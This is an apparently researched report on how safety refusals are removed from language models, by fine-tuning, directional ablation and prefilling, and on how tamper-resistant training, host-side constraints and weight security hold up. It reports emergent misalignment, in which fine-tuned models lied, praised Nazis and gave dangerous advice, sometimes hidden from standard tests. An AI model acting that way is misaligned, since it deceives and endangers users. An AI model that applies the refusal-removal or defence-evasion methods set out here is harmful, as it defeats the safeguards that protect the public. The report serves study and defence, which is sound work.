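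Fine-tuning did not remove every refusal. The researchers also wrote 16 harder prompts, on subjects such as malware and theft. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 of them directly and refused the other six until the researchers led up to them over several turns of conversation. The original GPT-4 refused those six even then. The 95% success rate was measured on prompts drawn from the same sources as the training data, so it overstates how fully fine-tuning removed refusals on other prompts.

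### Safety lost by accident

The Alpaca and Dolly results in the table cover customers who are not trying to remove refusals. Both datasets are public collections of everyday instructions and answers. One epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies nearly sixfold. Safety weakened most consistently on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. In tests on Llama-2, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

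*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a bigger effect on GPT-4. Training on benign datasets raised the average harmfulness of its replies from 1.07 to 4.6 on the same five-point scale. That study used 520 different test prompts and reported average scores instead of the share of replies that scored 5, so the size of the gap between the two studies is uncertain. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in models that process speech and other sound.

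Fine-tuning on benign examples can remove refusals. A common explanation is that a few unusual examples push the weights against the earlier safety training. They can cause the loss, but it also happens without them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 benign examples at a time, and harmful-reply rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The rates rose about as much with randomly chosen examples as with those that conflicted most or least with safety training.

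Guo and colleagues think the cause lies in how sensitive refusals are to small changes in certain weights. For a given weight matrix, let g be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. If the weights move slightly along a direction v of length one, that log-probability changes at a rate of g·v. The researchers averaged the square of this rate over 100 safety prompts and took the largest value that any direction gives:

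A = max over v of the average of (g·v)²

When A is large, a small change to the weights in the worst direction can greatly alter the chance of a refusal. After fine-tuning, A rose 11.2-fold for refusals in the last layer's MLP output matrix, but only about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. This matches the models' behaviour, since accuracy on those questions fell by only about 10%.

The fine-tuned model still carried a signal to refuse. When Guo and colleagues decoded the residual stream layer by layer, refusal words still became more likely towards the end of the network, but compliance words became even more likely. Starting the model's reply with a refusal phrase cut harmful replies by 50% without changing the weights, and training on a few safety examples restored refusals. The researchers took the internal measurements on a model they had safety-trained themselves, which may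 be more fragile than a commercial one.

Accidental loss of refusals matters to customers because they may not notice it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students, trusts the model's original safety training, and ends up with a tutor that answers harmful requests. Providers also cannot treat a drop in refusals after fine-tuning as proof that the customer is malicious.

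### What has happened to the models and the screening

Nearly all of these hosted models are no longer available. OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of model retirements. It also scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and customers' fine-tuned versions of both models for retirement on 23 October 2026. The 2023 percentages are therefore evidence about the method, but do not measure what customers could do to a current model.

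OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and fine-tuned versions of the later models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working there on 14 January 2027. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of GPT-4o through its own platform, plans to keep hosting its customers' versions until 31 March 2027.

Screening of training data has become stricter since the first experiments. As far as Qi and colleagues knew, none of their datasets set off OpenAI's checks, not even the explicitly harmful ones. OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts after Zhan and colleagues reported their results, although Zhan and colleagues' own examples still got through at the time. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reports that OpenAI's filter was blocking the paper's harmful datasets for GPT-4 by December 2023. Training data that passed a provider's screening has still removed refusals, which Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025)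 confirmed in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* on models they tuned through OpenAI's API.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety in a way that has little to do with refusals. They trained GPT-4o on coding conversations in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as summarised in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). None of this was in the training data. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

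The misalignment rate depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected for interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues discuss one possible interpretation, that a model trained to give people insecure code without telling them learns to act as an ill-intentioned assistant in general. But they also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data did misbehave when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

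Mixing in ordinary data can also hide misalignment from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for a code-like format. A customer whose data contained some insecure code could therefore deploy a misaligned model after it passed the standard test.

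Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment, though not in every model. Training on insecure code raised GPT-4o's misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 test prompts. But only two of 12 open-weight models showed the effect consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models that also have more than 200 billion parameters. Tests on small open-weight models may therefore understate the effect in the large models that providers host.

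A well-meaning customer can prevent or reduce this misalignment by stopping training early or lowering the learning rate. Models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs on open-weight models where misalignment appeared, stopping early prevented it and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of its original value, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

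Emergent misalignment differs from the removal of refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests. Counting refusals before and after fine-tuning could therefore miss the misalignment.

### What each route demands of the user

Ablation and API fine-tuning can both produce a model that rarely refuses, but they require different things from the person doing it.

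| | Directional ablation | Fine-tuning through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box: activations to find the direction, then activations or weights to erase it | An account that the provider allows to fine-tune |
| Data | Harmful and harmless instructions, with no answers | At least 10 examples at OpenAI, each with a reply |
| Technical work | Choose a layer and token position, then edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream | Write the examples and start the job |
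| Reported cost | Under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model | Under $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, under $245 for GPT-4 |
| Result | With the weights, an edited copy that the user keeps | A hosted model that the provider can withdraw |

The costs are not directly comparable. The ablation figure excludes the cost of obtaining the weights, which for a closed-weight model would mean stealing them or getting the developer's permission. Most of the GPT-4 figure is the cost of the labour to prepare the examples.

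Directional ablation and API fine-tuning differ mainly in the access they require. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes attackers who can read and modify weights from those who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the outputs.

Fine-tuning requires example replies, but in practice this has been a weak barrier. Zhan and colleagues got theirs from an open-weight model, and the identity-changing examples contained no harmful answers. Fine-tuning also spares customers the technical decisions that ablation involves, but it gives them less control. If a job fails to remove refusals, the customer cannot look inside the model to find out why, and can only change the data or the few settings on offer.

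Stanford HAI argues in a brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones. That was a fair description of trained-in refusals in 2023, when fine-tuning on ten examples removed more refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo than from Llama-2 7B. It is less accurate about provider-run safeguards, which still apply to a fine-tuned model. The provider also has the training file and knows which account submitted it.

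## Whether the two routes change the same thing, and whether training can block them

Ablation and fine-tuning can leave a model behaving in almost the same way. When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B, its refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01. When they instead fine-tuned the model for about ten minutes on 243 harmful requests with compliant replies, the score fell to 0.00. These results leave open whether the two methods change the same thing inside the model. If they do, training that protects against one should also protect against the other.

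### A fine-tune could contain the ablation edit

The change that weight orthogonalization makes to a matrix W is

ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

Here r is a column of numbers and rᵀW is a row, so their product is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of rᵀW. A matrix like this has rank one. In the earlier toy example, rᵀW is (3, 2), and both rows of the change, [[−1.8, −1.2], [−2.4, −1.6]], are multiples of it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and common way to fine-tune, builds its updates in the same form. It leaves W as it is, learns two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

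W′ = W + BA

B has as many rows as W, and A has as many columns as W. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, and it is small. Arditi and colleagues used a rank of 16. With a rank of one, setting B = −r and A = rᵀW gives W + BA = W − r(rᵀW), which is the orthogonalized matrix.

For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, B and A contain 8,192 numbers each, or 16,384 in total. The matrix itself contains about 67 million, which is 4,096 times as many. Higher ranks allow larger edits. Shi and colleagues tried erasing up to 12 directions at once in GLM-5.3-Flash. This changes each matrix by a rank of at most 12, so a rank-16 update could represent it too.

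In principle, then, a fine-tuning service could produce an ablated model without the customer or the provider intending it, but there are good reasons to doubt that this usually happens. The customer does not know r or W and can only supply examples, not set B and A. Gradient descent can arrive at any change that makes the example replies more likely, and ablation is only one of many such changes. The provider may also train all the weights instead of using LoRA, or adapt only some of the matrices.

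Fine-tuning that adapts only some of a model's matrices may be unable to reproduce the full ablation edit. Researchers often apply LoRA only to the attention blocks, and ablating only those blocks barely reduced refusals in GLM-5.3-Flash. However, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) found that attention-only fine-tuning can remove refusals in four other open-weight models. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning can remove refusals without reproducing the full ablation edit.

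### What happens to the refusal direction

If fine-tuning works like ablation, harmful requests should end up with a smaller component along r than before.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on ordinary training data. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. They computed each original model's refusal direction at the last token before the reply, then measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along that same direction after fine-tuning. Where refusal had weakened, a median of 43% of the original separation remained, compared with 88% in the other versions.

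They repeated the measurement with a harmfulness direction computed at the last token of the user's request, and the separation along that direction did not shrink. The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but much less so when they began to answer.

The separation shrank because harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful one scores 1, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning. After training on the Alpaca instructions, it scored 0.52 and the model answered it. After training on arithmetic word problems instead, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused. Across all 138 versions, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained. Cao and colleagues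 do not claim that the shrinkage causes the compliance, since both could result from some other change.

Some of the lost signal had moved instead of disappearing. In the fine-tuned models where refusal had weakened, a classifier trained on the original models kept only 38% of its separation, measured just before the reply. A new classifier trained on each fine-tuned model recovered 67%.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction rotated as they fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on reasoning problems and everyday dialogue. They recomputed the direction at intervals and measured its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity fell in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch, and the direction always drifted strongly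 in the layers near the output.

A small fall in similarity can be measurement error, though. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports repeated estimates of the direction from different samples of prompts, with no fine-tuning in between. The similarity between estimates mostly stayed above 0.9, but it was only 0.7 to 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3-8B.

### Harmful fine-tuning does more than erase one direction

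Lee and colleagues used harmful training data instead, fine-tuning six open-weight models on up to 100 examples each. A classifier trained on the original models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after 100 examples, giving the harmful prompt the higher score in 75% to 99.5% of harmful–harmless pairs. The models' ability to distinguish these prompts seems to come mainly from pretraining, since three base models without safety training separated them almost as well as their safety-trained versions. This would explain why removing refusals leaves the ability largely intact.

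The researchers then ran each fine-tuned model alongside its original and, at every step of the reply, copied one layer's activations from the original into the fine-tuned model. Copying a layer past a certain depth restored refusals, so the fine-tuned model's later layers could still produce a refusal when they received the right activations.

This allows a direct test of whether fine-tuning works like ablation. If fine-tuning had only erased the refusal direction, putting back the component along that direction should restore as many refusals as copying the whole layer does. On Llama-3.1-8B, it restored few. Summarising the copied activations with a single direction also had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, but on OLMo-2-13B it could reproduce the full effect. Fine-tuning therefore seems to resemble ablation more closely in some models than in others.

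The weight changes support the same conclusion. An ablation edit lies entirely along the refusal direction r, while well under 1% of the fine-tuning update did. That share was about 2.1 to 2.5 times what chance would predict, but Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would contain only about one part in 4,096 of an update.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) first ablated five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by editing their weights, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a public instruction dataset in which, by their estimate, about 0.1% of the replies were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%.

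When training brought refusals back, it reversed less than 1% of the edit. It changed the weights along the refusal direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but the change was almost unrelated to what the edit had removed. The models had learned to refuse in some other way, which the researchers did not identify. With a different dataset and reinforcement learning, however, the refusal rate stayed at 7%.

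Both studies found that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction more than chance would predict, but that most of its effect comes from other changes. So a hosted fine-tune could include the ablation edit, but in most cases it probably doesn't. The measurements require access to a model's activations or weights, so they all come from open-weight models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. For a model like GPT-4o, only the companies that host it could check.

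### How well tamper-resistant training works

Developers can try to train a model so that its refusals survive later tampering. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model still tends to refuse afterwards. SEAM links harmful and harmless tasks so that fine-tuning a model on harmful data also ruins its general ability, which would leave an attacker with a model that complies with harmful requests but performs poorly.

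Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences but tested them in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test them all in the same way. Six of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on benign data, and one alters its internal representations while it runs. For each pairing of a model and an attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful model within the benchmark's limit on lost ability. This is a much harder test than a single attack with default settings, and closer to what a determined attacker would do.

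The six harmful fine-tuning methods had similar effects. Average compliance across the 21 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Benign fine-tuning also raised compliance. The attack on internal representations had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger size offered no protection in a smaller experiment, where compliance after harmful fine-tuning was 0.93 for Llama-3 70B and 0.83 for the 8B version.

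The five hardened models were versions of Llama-3 8B that other researchers had released. Only two of them did better than the ordinary version in any respect:

- TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model.
- CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart, reduced the damage from benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against malicious attacks its average score was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

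Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without losing ability. The defences did better against a weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's compliance score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3 8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every score was at least 0.82.

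The weakened attack is unrealistic for open weights, because anyone who has them can train for any number of steps on any data. But the provider of a fine-tuning API can cap the number of steps and screen the data, so a defence that fails on a downloaded model might still be useful on a hosted one.

### Whether resistance to one route carries over to the other

TamperBench's nine attacks did not include directional ablation. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested ablation on models with defences against fine-tuning, and it defeated several of those defences. On three sets of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B with the SEAM defence answered at most 2% of prompts before ablation and 73% to 96% after it.

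Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates ablation during training and makes the ablated model worse at producing harmful text. They tested ART alongside several fine-tuning defences, including Vaccine, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers after each attack.

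| Defence | After fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART, a defence against ablation, cut the success of ablation by about a third but made no difference to fine-tuning. TAR and Vaccine, which are defences against fine-tuning, reduced the success of both attacks, though ablation still succeeded about four times in five. Combining TAR with ART gave the most balanced protection, but each attack still succeeded at least 43% of the time. These results are roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning and ablation overlap only in part.

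The ablation figures from the paper's main experiments count a prompt as a success if any of 96 differently edited models answered it. When the attacker had to choose a single edit in advance, the success rate on the same prompts was 58% against SEAM and only 6% against TAR. But each edit changed only one layer, so editing every layer might work better. Results against TAR also varied a lot. The full search succeeded only 26% of the time in one experiment, compared with 83% in the table. TAR again lowered the model's MMLU score, to 47.4% from 68.0% for the undefended model.

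Results for ReFAT, which simulates erasing the refusal direction during training, also suggest that resistance to ablation does not carry over to fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues cite ReFAT as one of two defences that block attacks along that direction. But when Hossain and colleagues tested a ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B in TamperBench, it was not among the defences that showed even partial gains. More generally, Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of the fine-tuning process rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

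Another way to resist ablation is to give a model several refusal directions, so that erasing one leaves others working. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this is possible. After training, three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters each had seven or eight directions that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Four to six of these, when added alone, each made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. These counts do not show how well the models would resist someone estimating and erasing all the directions together.

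Kuo and colleagues argue that the defences fail because they all suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in the model. If so, it may help to weaken the model's ability to produce harmful answers instead of protecting its refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by pruning weights. After fine-tuning on benign data, the pruned models scored 32% to 88% lower for harmfulness than unpruned ones. The smallest of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, benefited most and the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, benefited least, which suggests that pruning may help much larger models less. Benign fine-tuning is also a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

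### Constraints that only a host can impose

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can decide which weights may change, add terms to the training loss, and edit the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it.

One possible defence is to freeze the layers that seem to matter for refusal. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the depth at which copying activations had restored refusals, then repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates still fell to nearly zero in all six models. When they froze the first 18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, training removed refusals through the later layers instead, and the depth at which copying restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

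Freezing worked better when there was little harmful data. Llama-3.1-8B still refused harmful requests after training on 10 harmful examples, but no longer did after 25. When 5% of a mixed dataset was harmful, the model with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts, but at 15% it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it could not stop a customer who chooses how many to include.

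Du and colleagues tried a penalty instead. They added a term to the training loss that grows when the activations' components along the original refusal direction change:

L = L_task + α × (change in the components along r)

Here L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A strong penalty throughout training hurt task performance, so the method applies it only at the start, when the direction drifts fastest. The tests used Llama-2 7B on plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on benign data raised the rate of non-refusals from 6.1% to 61.2%, but with the early penalty it rose only to 20.5%. Adding 1,000 safety examples lowered it to 12.9%. Accuracy on the reasoning task was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

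The defence also helped when the training data included 100 harmful examples. The non-refusal rate was 67.1% with no defence, 46.4% with the safety examples alone, 39.8% with the early penalty alone and 15.2% with both. An existing layer-freezing defence raised it to 76.2%. The penalty also kept the refusal direction closer to its original position, which supports the idea that drift contributes to the loss of refusals. However, harmful examples made up less than 1% of the training data, so this test resembled the conditions in which freezing worked more than those in which it failed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) extends the approach from a single direction to a cone of them.

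A host can also repair the model after training. Lee and colleagues broke each fine-tuning update into rank-one parts and removed the two largest. After short, attention-only fine-tuning, this restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% on four models. But on Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three epochs of training and only 35% after eight. An attacker who changed the loss to spread the update over many parts defeated the repair completely.

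A customer who only uploads examples cannot change the loss, but may be able to choose the number of epochs. The provider also might not notice that the repair had failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the update. When set to wrongly flag 5% of benign fine-tunes, it caught only three of 14 failed repairs.

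## What a thief of model weights gains from removing refusals

A provider must run the fine-tuning itself to freeze layers, add a penalty to the training loss or repair the fine-tuned model. Someone who steals the weights escapes these measures and nearly every other protection the provider has. The theft itself removes most of that protection, so removing refusals afterwards adds less harm than it might seem.

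### From the provider's servers to the thief's

| Stage | What the thief needs | What the provider's safeguards lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | A way into the provider's systems and a way to get terabytes of data out | The power to revoke access, withdraw the model or update it |
| Run the model | Enough processors, and software that matches the model's architecture | Filters, usage logs, account bans and control of the system prompt |
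| Remove the refusals | A few hundred instructions for ablation, or a few example replies for fine-tuning | Most trained-in refusals |
| Use the model | Computing power for every reply, and whatever else the task requires | Nothing more, but any gaps in the model's knowledge remain |

Frontier models are slow to copy because of their size. In a report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) estimates that the largest models take up terabytes. Sending two terabytes would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, or 185 days at one megabit per second. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth and requires two people to approve access to its weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought limits on output rates were extremely useful and compatible with normal business,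 while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

A thief may be able to steal a secondary copy of the weights instead of the main one. RAND warns that backups, leftover training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies may have weaker protection, and that a security team may not know they exist. It also cites news reports that models from Meta and Mistral leaked irreversibly, and it ranks at least one of them among the best models of its day.

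Stolen weights are a more lasting problem than stolen login details because a provider can't cut off access to a copy on someone else's computers. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key that gave them access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights.

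To run the model, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning how its weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees need to know it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. Getting software that runs the model could take more work, since a closed model may have features that public software doesn't support.

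Once a thief runs the model on their own hardware, the safeguards run by the provider no longer apply. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block more requests. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only because of its skill at cyberattacks. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights and ran them would therefore have Mythos 5, without having to remove any refusals.

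The provider also can no longer see what people do with the model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cyber operations that used Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case the company disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It could not have done any of this with a stolen model, because the requests would not have reached its servers.

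From May 2025 to April 2026, a mistake at Anthropic let about 50,000 people working for its data vendors use its models without one of these safeguards, the classifiers that block dangerous biology, in roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no concerning misuse in the 62 that its search flagged outside authorised testing. This is mildly reassuring about accidental loss of a safeguard but is weak evidence about theft, because these people were doing paid work on a service that Anthropic controlled. A thief would have chosen the model for a purpose and could also remove its refusals.

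### How much ablation adds

A thief might get past many refusals without editing the weights. Whoever hosts a model can write the first words of its reply, such as "Sure", and let the model continue. Because safety training mostly affects how replies begin, this can be enough to produce a harmful answer. Developers know about the problem. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic measures how susceptible its models are to prefilled text.

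Where that trick fails, ablation still costs little compared with using the model. In the 2024 experiments, it cost under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. RAND estimated that year that running a frontier model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $5 would have bought at least a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The $63 training cost in the GPT-4 fine-tuning experiment would have bought at least 12.6 million tokens, and the experiment's full $245 cost at least 49 million. A thief running 100 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens per second, would generate 49 million tokens in under three hours.

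These figures come from different models, and larger models cost more to ablate. Even if the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, ablating a 1.4-trillion-parameter model would cost only about $100. Either way of removing refusals is a small part of the total cost for anyone who plans to use a stolen model for more than a day.

Fine-tuning can require much more hardware than ablation, depending on the method. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fills 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training all the weights with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per weight, enough to fill 200 of these processors, because the software also stores gradients and running averages. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory because it trains far fewer numbers. It still requires computing gradients, unlike ablation by averaging, but a thief who can serve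 the model probably has most of the hardware needed to fine-tune it with LoRA.

The main reason to think that ablation changes little for a thief is that anyone with the weights can already fine-tune them. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, even through an API. A thief can use as many examples as they like and choose every training setting, without the provider's screening.

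Ablation demands less than fine-tuning because it needs no example answers, no training run and less skill, but the difference is modest. An open-weight model can write the answers, as one did for the GPT-4 experiment, and fine-tuning Llama-3 8B took about ten minutes. Someone who has already broken into a leading AI company and got its model running elsewhere is unlikely to lack the skill for fine-tuning. Ablation also has technical pitfalls, such as missing some of the matrices that need to be changed.

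The ease of removing refusals would matter more if the weights leaked to the public, because many people with little expertise would then have them. Even so, only one person would need to know how to do it, since everyone else could download the modified model. Hobbyists already publish ablated versions of open-weight models, and someone could do the same with a leaked one.

Ablation helps a thief most when the developer has hardened the model against fine-tuning, because it can defeat defences such as SEAM. Fine-tuning may help where ablation damages reasoning or leaves refusals behind, as it did for violence and hate in GLM-5.3-Flash. The thief can try each, combine them and keep the version that works best, and no provider can interrupt. Developers who rely on tamper-resistant training therefore have to consider both methods.

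Ablation would probably save a capable thief some hours of work and at most a few hundred dollars compared with LoRA fine-tuning on an ordinary model. No experiment has measured this on a stolen frontier model, and a very large model with unfamiliar software could take longer with either method.

How much a thief gains from removing refusals depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. Models seldom refuse ordinary programming, mathematics or AI research, so a government that stole one to speed up its own AI development could use it almost unaltered. Removing refusals matters more to a thief who wants help with biological weapons, because safety training teaches models to refuse those requests.

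Published plans and assessments treat refusals as little protection after a theft. According to RAND, once an attacker has the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". RAND lists only two prerequisites, computing power and the architecture, and does not mention refusals. When OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of releasing gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity instead of assuming its refusals would hold.

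Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, deals with theft separately from misuse by customers. In thezvi's summary of version 3.4, the policy recommends that the whole industry prevent any significant increase in catastrophic risk from users "or from theft of model weights", even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. A developer that trusted refusals to survive a theft would have less reason to treat the theft as a catastrophic risk, although the policy's wording does not explicitly assume that refusals will fail.

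### Who could steal the weights

If refusals offer so little protection after a theft, the security of the weights matters far more. RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to military takeover. It defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. The higher levels call for independent layers of security, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the others.

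| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
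| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The few operations such a state ranks highest | 8 |

At SL3, a developer reduces the number of employees with access to the weights and requires them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. At SL4, the developer builds critical protections into hardware, including limits on how fast data can leave, and uses confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a processor is using them. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers.

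RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first version of detailed requirements for that level. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would significantly slow the most capable states. The levels are therefore only a rough guide to security, and a developer that reaches one may still fail to stop the attackers listed beside it.

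On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below level 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same placement, but Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

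Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked into how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more to protect themselves and that the government should require it.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterisation of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise rating, because outsiders can miss private controls, though they can also miss weaknesses.

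According to Faisal, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, met the standard of protecting against such attackers, and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

Anthropic's own account also fits a rating close to RAND's level 3 (SL3). Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections (AI Safety Level 3, a category from its own policy, not RAND's scale). Ai.rud.is reports that these cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, which overlaps heavily with SL3. But RAND also includes insiders at that level, whereas Anthropic excludes sophisticated ones. This could put Anthropic slightly below SL3, depending on how skilled an insider has to be to count as sophisticated. Anthropic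 lists ten controls on its weights but redacts its caveats about six of them, so readers cannot judge how well those six work.

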